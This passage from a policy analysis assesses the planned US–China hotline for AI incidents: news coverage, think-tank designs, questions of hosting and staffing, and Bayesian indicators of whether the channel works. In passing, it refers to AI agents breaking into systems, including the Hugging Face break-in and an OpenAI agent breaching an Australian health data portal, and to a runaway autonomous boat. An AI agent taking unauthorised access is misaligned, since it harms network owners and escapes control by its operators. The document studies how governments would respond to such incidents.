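News reports disagree about how far the channel had progressed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story based on US Treasury Secretary Bessent's prepared remarks, reported that the two sides "had agreed to establish" a direct line for warning each other of a serious incident. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that they were "establishing" it (正在建立), which implies that work was under way. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported only that the United States hoped to build it with China. Hong Kong's etnet, in *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026), reported that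 the two countries had already set up a mechanism for contacting each other directly, which suggests that the channel was finished.

The Reuters version is the safest because it matches both September texts. The Hong Kong version probably merges the dialogue, which did exist, with the channel. The same confusion recurs in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story published ten days later, which described a "dialogue" in which the two countries can notify each other of threats. Because of this confusion, anyone using press reports to check whether the hotline works should expect some to say that it does.

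In the speech, Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents, which restores some kind of threshold. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports him as saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. If "its models" means the sender's own, the channel would be narrower than the September sentence suggests. The United States could use it to warn China about an American agent, but a Chinese company in the position of Hugging Face, which knew of the attack before OpenAI did, would have no warning to send and would need a channel that also carries questions. One reporter's paraphrase is weak evidence for this restriction, and the negotiators may not have discussed the point.

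### Shenzhen, and the exchange due in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Straits Times had reported beforehand that the two leaders would try to bring the hotline "closer to fruition".

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents had agreed to keep a person involved whenever armed forces use AI to make a decision, and not to let AI take major military actions on its own. That agreement is separate from the incident channel, which the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* does not mention among the results. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's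 version but much vaguer.

VOA reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work. The understanding still has some bearing on a hotline, because a warning is useful only if somebody can stop what is happening, and a military that lets its software choose when to fire may have nobody who can. However, the understanding does not specify how a warning would be delivered.

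It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November exchange took place. Bessent's remarks in September suggested it would be in Shenzhen, so officials may have held it alongside the summit. After the summit, however, UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November and were preparing the agenda and participant list, partly online. It did not name an official who had confirmed the date. A photo caption on a Caixin commentary of 24 November, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), also described the exchange as still to come, though it may only repeat the September announcement.

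No published account establishes whether officials met on the 27th, who attended or what they agreed. The commerce ministry does announce such meetings. It publicised the first AI session within days, and the Egyptian news site El Balad, in *الصين والولايات المتحدة تعقدان الاجتماع الأول لمجموعة العمل الزراعي*, relays its statements on two other meetings that November: a video session of the new US–China trade board on the 13th, and farming talks in Beijing in the week of the planned AI exchange. Silence from the ministry about the AI exchange would therefore suggest a postponement, but not prove one, because governments are more guarded about AI incidents than about farm trade.

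Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit near Miami, but had not yet done so by 5 December. The US government has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any news about the channel would more likely come from the two leaders' talks than from the summit's joint text.

### What the governments have left out

Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP before Shenzhen that the real questions were whether the text defines an incident "and who sits at each end". Neither government has since published anything that answers either question.

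| | What officials have said | What they have not published |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Bessent and He lead the dialogue | Which office in each capital would receive a message |
| Triggers | "Incidents", later "serious incidents" | A definition, or who decides whether a case meets it |
| Response time | Warnings should be prompt | A deadline for acknowledging or answering one |
| Equipment | The channel is to be "direct" | Whether it carries speech or text, and how it is secured |
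| Staffing | Nothing | Hours, languages and rank |
| Tests | Nothing | Any test, or a plan for one |

The missing host matters most because the other answers partly depend on it. Huxiu wrote in September that Bessent was in charge for the Americans, while nobody on the Chinese side had clearly taken on the hotline. It also described a disagreement over who decides whether a case is a serious threat to national security. It wrote that China wants equal terms and does not want one government to define the threshold alone. This is a commentator's reading, not a leak from the negotiations, but the dispute is plausible. If each side set its own threshold, Washington could report very little and still complain when Beijing did the same.

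If the channel stays with the trade teams, it will benefit from officials who already know each other, since the New York and Washington talks in September were the eighth round of trade consultations. It will also benefit from a vice-premier's access to Xi, which is much better than that of the colonels who negotiate military procedures. The channel would suit a case like Hugging Face, where a company has caused damage and neither country is about to use force.

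News of the runaway boat, by contrast, would have to go from the Pentagon to the Treasury, then to He's staff, and then to the Chinese navy, all before 04:00. The separate memorandum on military crisis communication might cover the boat instead. But neither September text specifies which line to use for an accident that involves both AI and armed forces, so two duty officers in Washington could each assume that the other had sent the warning.

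The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so a trade dispute could also interrupt it. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November. If the truce collapses in January, either government might suspend the consultations in protest. Neither has disclosed which arrangement the incident channel belongs to, so it is unclear whether the channel would stop too.

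### Is ten weeks a long time?

By 5 December, 71 days had passed since the White House released its text. The Washington–Moscow hotline took the same time to go from a signed memorandum to service in 1963. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI channel, because the 1963 memorandum specified the circuits and the cable route, which let engineers start work immediately. The September sentence does not identify which buildings to connect.

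The AI channel is closer to where the Moscow line stood in April 1963, when the Soviet Union had accepted the idea but the details were still open. The two governments settled them on 20 June. The US–China military line took four years to go from American proposal to agreement, but only two more months to reach the first test call. In both cases, installing the equipment was quick once the governments had agreed on what they wanted. Ten weeks of silence is therefore normal for a channel at this stage, but it does not rule out a wait of four years.

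The two governments could also have opened a line without announcing it, though that would be odd, since they publicised the plan at a summit and a working hotline would be a success for both leaders. Such a line could be as simple as an exchange of telephone numbers between Bessent's staff and He's, which would take an afternoon and might be better than nothing in an emergency.

### Britain's proposal and Australia's dialogue

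In a speech in Doha on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for cooperation with China on AI risks. "We need not agree on everything", she said, but the two sides could agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting", testing, and keeping humans in control (*UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026)). Wickham, in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*, describes this as a call for hotlines between the West and China.

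The line between China and "the West" was proposed in a speech, and that day's reports mention no reply from Beijing. An intelligence chief would not normally negotiate such a line. It would also be hard to set up in practice because "the West" has no duty officer. China would need a separate link with each country, or a shared directory of contact points like those for nuclear accidents and cyber incidents. Some contacts in those directories do not reply, and a new directory would have the same problem. The proposal still addresses a gap, because an American channel would do little for London if a British company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network.

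China has also agreed on an AI arrangement with Australia, where an OpenAI agent had breached the government's health data portal. After the two prime ministers met in Beijing in November, their joint statement announced a mechanism for exchanging views on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. UDN mentions no hotline for incidents, so if Australian officials found a Chinese agent in the same portal, they would presumably contact the Chinese embassy first.

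## Indicators for judging an AI crisis channel from outside

When Washington and Beijing open their channel for AI incidents, outsiders will probably learn of it from a press release. After that, they will have to judge it from small pieces of evidence, such as a job advert or an official's remark about a test. It is easier to decide which evidence should count before the governments start producing it.

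Observers should not judge the channel by whether either country slows its AI development. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the planned channel would not restrain innovation in either country and has no means of enforcement or verification. She treats it as a confidence-building measure, meant to make accidents less likely to escalate. A government could therefore keep building more powerful models and still use the channel well, as long as it reports accidents and answers messages about them.

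### What observers have proposed

The most detailed designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Soon after the May 2026 Beijing summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggested civilian hosts for each end. The State Department would lead on the American side because it already runs the American NRRC. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, would supply technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator.

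Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry only technical facts about dangers both countries share, such as malfunctions, thefts by criminals and accidental damage across a border. Accusations and intelligence would go elsewhere. They expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both think they benefit from it. They also want staff to exchange non-emergency messages regularly so that the link stays ready.

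They also propose shared incident categories and a standard notification form. Their definition covers a single event in which an AI system puts lives or property at risk and governments have to respond urgently and on a large scale, so a model that gradually gets worse would not qualify.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue with four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting up notification procedures and reviewing incidents afterwards. Their model is the 1998 agreement on military maritime safety, which they cite as evidence that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly and stays narrow. But that agreement produced meetings and no way to communicate during a crisis. Only the notification procedures would help an official who urgently needs to give the other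 country bad news. The reviews could still improve the next call by making both sides compare what each thought had happened.

Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, want the United States and China to form "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. In 2024 Ruhl had suggested that the two governments notify each other of major AI training runs and of new AI-enabled military systems entering service, much as the United States and Russia announce missile launches. Such notices would give the channel's staff messages to translate when there is no crisis. They would also reveal a good deal about each country's progress to a competitor, so the exchanges about incidents that Elmgren and Koh discuss look easier to negotiate.

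The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, is more sceptical of the NRRC as a model. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, likes its short, formatted messages because agreeing on the format would require governments to settle technical and procedural questions. But the NRRCs send notices about weapons that governments own, whereas private companies hold most of the information about advanced AI. She concludes that a copy of the NRRC would be pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. This goes too far, since a government whose networks are under attack could use the channel to ask the other government about it even if no company had reported anything.

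In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo also puts reporting by companies first. The governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the relevant agencies designate emergency contact points for AI. These could later develop into a more formal mechanism. This proposal is the least ambitious and the easiest to test, since either side could message the other's contact points and time the replies.

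A contact point may still have nobody useful to pass the message to. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where powerful officials don't understand advanced models and those who do have little power. CAISI can evaluate a model but cannot stop its release, and in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days in the job. Bessent has the president's backing, but his staff is small and the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI. In China, several agencies have a claim to the subject, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate the risks. According to the paper, leaders who endorse talks under these conditions get "a channel rather than a process".

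MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the poor results in Geneva in 2024 to a mismatch between the American delegation of technical experts and the Chinese delegation of political and foreign policy officials. They propose sending senior officials and technical experts to the talks together. The Asia Society, however, describes the same American delegation as coming from generalist diplomatic and White House offices. If informed observers can't agree on whether a delegation was technical, an announcement that "experts attended" is weak evidence of technical expertise. It would be more useful to know whether anyone came from an office that tests models.

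Hardly any of these proposals are stated as tests of whether a channel works. Ruhl comes closest when he writes that setting up a hotline is not enough and that both sides have to use it. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, makes the same point as a warning in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, where he takes the 2023 balloon call as a sign of how an AI hotline might fall into disuse. The Asia Society's analysis contains a different test, whether an arrangement outlasts the people who made it. The Geneva talks did not survive the change of American president.

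The rest is design advice, but most of it implies a test. For example, if a channel should have a named host, an outsider can ask which office would open a message sent tonight. If the channel should be used routinely, the test is how many messages it carries.

One test implied by the advice about definitions is to give both governments the same past cases and see whether they sort them the same way. Nobody seems to have done this. The Hugging Face break-in shows why it would be useful. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a notification is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, so a similar break-in across the border would qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard the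 same break-in probably would not qualify. It probably would not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition either, because a few specialists dealt with it.

Two rival governments would have more trouble agreeing than those experts, who are friendly and write in the same language. Kimmel notes that "secure and controllable" AI can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own industry from foreign threats. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) report in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that a workshop of AI companies and academics could not settle which model behaviours should count as an incident. If Washington and Beijing classified only seven of ten cases the same way, then in the other three, one government would expect a message that the other saw no reason to send.

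### Civilian or military hosts

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts most. They write that after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues and in effect made the DTL unusable, without formally suspending it. But Kimmel points out that Beijing also suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change at that time. A civilian host therefore protects a channel less than it seems to, especially if the channel belongs to trade talks that can break down over trade disputes.

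Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline. He and Melanie Sisson of Brookings belong to a group of American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua have convened since 2019. Both set out their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang worries about automated exchanges in cyberspace, in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. With a hotline, a government could say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

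A message that an operation is still under investigation is useful because the sender doesn't have to know the cause. It could go out within minutes, before anyone had read the logs. But on a military line, Chinese officers would still have to wait for clearance from the top leadership. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Neither a cyber regulator nor a colonel on night duty could decide how to respond to it.

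Godek and Elmgren propose that their dialogue handle most AI incidents and that existing defence channels, including the DTL, handle military AI in the physical world. Under that rule, the runaway boat would go to the DTL, with all its delays. It would also be unclear who should send the warning if software from a military laboratory got into a Chinese hospital's computers.

The American NRRC avoids some of this by mixing civilian and military staff. A State Department official directs it, and the deputy is an active-duty senior military officer, by tradition from the Air Force. Elmgren and Koh would copy this arrangement, but with a deputy from CAISI. Adding a military officer to that staff would cost little more, and the mix would probably work better than a purely civilian or purely military staff. Most known AI incidents in 2026 began in companies, so a civilian office is likely to hear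 of the next one first. It still needs a quick way to reach the armed forces when weapons are involved.

Each government could test that connection without the other's help. An examiner would give the host a made-up report at a random hour and time how long the report took to reach a fleet commander, or someone at an AI company who could open the logs. If this drill had taken three hours, Washington would know it could not have warned Beijing about the boat, however quickly the Chinese answered.

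### Which signs are hard to stage

A government may want a channel for appearances. Kimmel notes that either side might have reasons to talk but do nothing, such as to fill out a thin summit document or stall binding rules. An indicator is therefore more useful if a government that doesn't intend to use the channel would find it hard to meet.

Staffing an AI crisis channel is a bigger commitment than naming its host. Keeping one desk occupied around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. One desk for a technical expert and another for a linguist would need eight or nine people, or about ten with cover for holidays and illness. Evidence of such posts tends to appear in American budgets and job adverts, but Chinese staffing would be harder to see.

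| Indicator | Condition it bears on | Can outsiders see it? | How easy is it to stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments publicly commit to the channel | None by itself | Yes | Very easy |
| Each names a host office | Answering, authority | Yes | Easy |
| They publish a definition of an incident and a standard form | Credibility, reporting | Yes | Easy to sign, harder to apply |
| They publish a rule for AI accidents that involve armed forces | Authority | Yes | Easy |
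| They publish deadlines for an acknowledgement and for a decision-maker to join | Answering, authority | Yes | Easy to write, harder to keep |
| Technical and language staff are on duty day and night | Answering, credibility | Partly | Fairly hard |
| Staff exchange routine messages | Connection, answering | Only if governments release counts | Easy |
| Staff acknowledge no-notice checks on time | Connection, answering | Only if governments release results | Hard, if the hours are random |
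| The host can reach AI companies and the armed forces at night | Reporting, authority | Rarely | Fairly hard |
| AI companies have a legal duty to report incidents quickly | Reporting | Yes | Hard |
| The two sides have agreed how to support a claim of accident | Credibility | Partly | Fairly hard |
| A senior official takes an unscheduled call during a dispute | Authority | Sometimes, through leaks | Hard |
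| Both governments confirm using the channel in a real incident | All five | Yes | Very hard |

Most indicators that outsiders can easily see are also easy to stage. The main exception is a legal duty on AI companies, because a government has to pass the law in public and the companies may resist it. A confirmed use of the channel would be even better evidence, but nobody can arrange one, and a government that used the channel successfully might prefer not to disclose it.

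A high count of routine messages needs careful interpretation, because two offices could send each other papers on how to test models for a year and it would still be unclear whether either would report an embarrassing accident of its own. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from the formal notification of a particular incident to a designated authority. Elmgren and Koh build on a similar distinction.

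Shoker and colleagues argue that successful use of a hotline may depend on whether the two sides share views about the risks. Outsiders can't measure that directly, but Elmgren and Koh find some signs of it in China, where Xi has warned of technology slipping out of control and a 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese officials wrote the plan for domestic use, so it is a little more convincing than summit statements meant to please the United States. It shows that China takes AI accidents seriously, but not that it wants to discuss them with the United States.

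### "It passes its tests, so it will work in a crisis"

A perfect test record may be weak evidence that an AI crisis channel works, even though an official will probably cite one at some point to defend the channel.

Suppose news of an AI accident has already reached the American host. The message gets through with probability 0.999. If it does, someone in Beijing answers with probability 0.95. If someone answers, an official with authority engages in time with probability 0.4, and if that happens, the official understands and believes the message with probability 0.7. The call succeeds with probability

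0.999 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.27.

Ordinary test messages check only connection and answering. Even if both were perfect, the chance of success would rise only to 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 per cent. Raising authority from 0.4 to 0.6, with everything else unchanged, would bring it to 40 per cent.

Ordinary tests are still useful. If the Chinese office answered only 42 per cent of messages, as the IAEA's emergency contact points did in 2024, the call would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. Finding and fixing that fault would more than double the chance of success. A new channel is more likely than an old one to have such faults, so tests should be most useful in its first year.

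Passing a routine test adds little to an outsider's confidence in an AI crisis channel if bad lines pass almost as often as good ones. A good line here is one on which a decision-maker would reply in a crisis. Suppose an outsider thinks the channel is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 99 per cent of good lines and 90 per cent of bad lines pass the test. Among 100 lines of each kind, 189 would pass, and 99 of those would be good. A pass would therefore raise the outsider's belief that the line is good from 50 per cent to only 52 per cent.

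The channel will pass hundreds of tests, but later passes may add little to the first because the results are not independent. Most bad lines in this example have sound equipment and good duty officers but a minister who will not talk, so they will keep passing. If every line either always passed or always failed, the outsider's belief that the line works would stay at 52 per cent even after a hundred passes. If the results were independent, ten passes in a row would raise it to 72 per cent, and fifty would make the outsider almost certain.

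A failed test is much more informative than a pass. Only 1 of the 100 good lines fails, compared with 10 of the 100 bad ones, so a failure would lower the probability that a line is good from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. The routine test can expose some bad lines, but passing it does little to confirm that a line is good. An official who mentions only the passes therefore leaves out the results most useful for judging the line.

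Suppose the American host makes an unscheduled call during a dispute over Taiwan, and that a decision-maker would take the call on 80 per cent of good lines and 20 per cent of bad ones. If a decision-maker takes it, the estimated probability that the line is good rises from 50 per cent to 80 per cent, which makes this one call far stronger evidence than a year of routine tests.

The subject of the call matters too. If 60 per cent of bad lines would also carry a reassuring call like Milley's in 2020, an answer would raise the belief that the line works only to 57 per cent. A request to stop a ship or admit to a software fault would be a better test.

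The starting belief of 50 per cent may be generous. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. Six participants in unofficial AI talks were more hopeful about nearly all the topics. Both groups were small and drawn from one person's contacts, and they were rating topics for discussion, not a hotline. But an outsider who shares the former officials' pessimism might start at 20 per cent, and the same answered call under tension would then raise the belief to 50 per cent.

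Governments can't safely provoke a dispute to test a line, but they could make the calm-day tests harder. For example, one no-notice check in ten could require a named senior official to join within an hour. If 90 per cent of good lines and half of bad lines would pass, one success would raise the estimated probability that the line is good from 50 to 64 per cent. Governments could also agree to continue the checks during disputes, when a missed reply would be more informative. Beijing might well refuse both proposals. A refusal would also be informative, although a government can have honest reasons for not wanting foreign officials to summon its own at night.

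### Whether to publish the results

If the hosts published test results, a legislature could check whether the office it pays for works at night, and AI companies might be quicker to call an office with a good record. Al-Sayed worries that a channel between governments could hide safety failures that are the companies' responsibility. If the hosts published at least the number of incidents they had discussed, the public would know that something had happened, even if the details stayed secret.

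The case for secrecy is strongest for the messages themselves. A warning about a flaw in an AI system could help hackers until someone fixes the flaw. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. That seems right, since a government whose confidential warning leaks to the press will probably send fewer warnings.

Test results are less sensitive, but publishing them would change how people behave. Officials who expect a headline about every missed check would have a reason to choose easy checks, such as an announced message on a weekday morning. A duty officer's mistake could become a diplomatic incident. Publication would also make silence a more useful protest, because a government could show displeasure by letting the published score drop to zero.

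An annual summary would avoid most of these problems. It could give the number of no-notice checks, the share acknowledged by the deadline and the share that a senior official joined, without revealing the hours when either office is short of staff. The number of checks matters because, if the two sides ran one a month and all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, by the same calculation as for the DCL's hourly tests. With one a week, the upper limit would drop to about 6 per cent.

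The governments could instead show the full log to a few trusted people in confidence. In Washington that might be a committee of Congress, whose members include the president's opponents. China has no comparable body, so American outsiders would have an independent check on only the American side. Publishing the summary is better for that reason, even if it gives both governments some incentive to pick flattering tests. If the summaries appeared for three years and then stopped, outsiders would also know that something had changed.

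Neither government seems likely to volunteer test results. In June 2026, American officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. If CAISI helps run the AI channel, its test results may go unpublished for similar reasons.

### The AI incident channel on 5 December 2026

In the scores below, "met" means that public evidence supports the indicator. "Not met" means that the indicator requires the governments to publish, enact or confirm something, and they have not done so. "Unknown" means that what the indicator describes could exist without outsiders hearing of it.

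The public record is thin. The sentences ChinaTechNews quotes from the two governments state the commitment but give no operational details. In September, The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported doubts about whether the proposed system would be much use without the private sector. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the November summit in Shenzhen produced no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

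Low scores are normal for a channel ten weeks after its announcement, and the Asia Society expected the wider dialogue to take at least a year or two to produce results. The governments could immediately change four of the six "not met" scores by publishing a two-page document that named the hosts, defined an incident, set deadlines and assigned military cases. But these are mostly the indicators that are easiest to stage. Adding up the scores would therefore be misleading, because one difficult call that a senior official answered would be stronger evidence than all four.

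| Indicator | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitment by both governments | Met | Both published an agreement to establish the channel |
| Named host offices | Not met | Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither government has said who would receive a message |
| Published definition and standard form | Not met | The texts say only "incidents" |
| Published rule for accidents involving armed forces | Not met | A separate military memorandum is still under negotiation |
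| Published deadlines | Not met | Officials have said only that warnings should be prompt |
| Technical and language staff day and night | Unknown | Neither government has described the staffing |
| Routine messages | Unknown | Neither has said that the channel is open |
| No-notice checks acknowledged on time | Unknown | Neither has announced a test or a plan for one |
| Host can reach companies and armed forces at night | Unknown | No drill is public |
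| Legal duty on AI companies to report quickly | Not met | The United States has no federal duty, and China's fast deadlines are mainly for the owners of damaged networks |
| Agreed ways to support a claim of accident | Unknown | Unofficial experts have discussed standards, but the governments have published none |
| Senior official takes an unscheduled call during a dispute | Unknown | No such call on this channel is public |
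| Confirmed use in a real incident | Not met | Neither government has reported using it |
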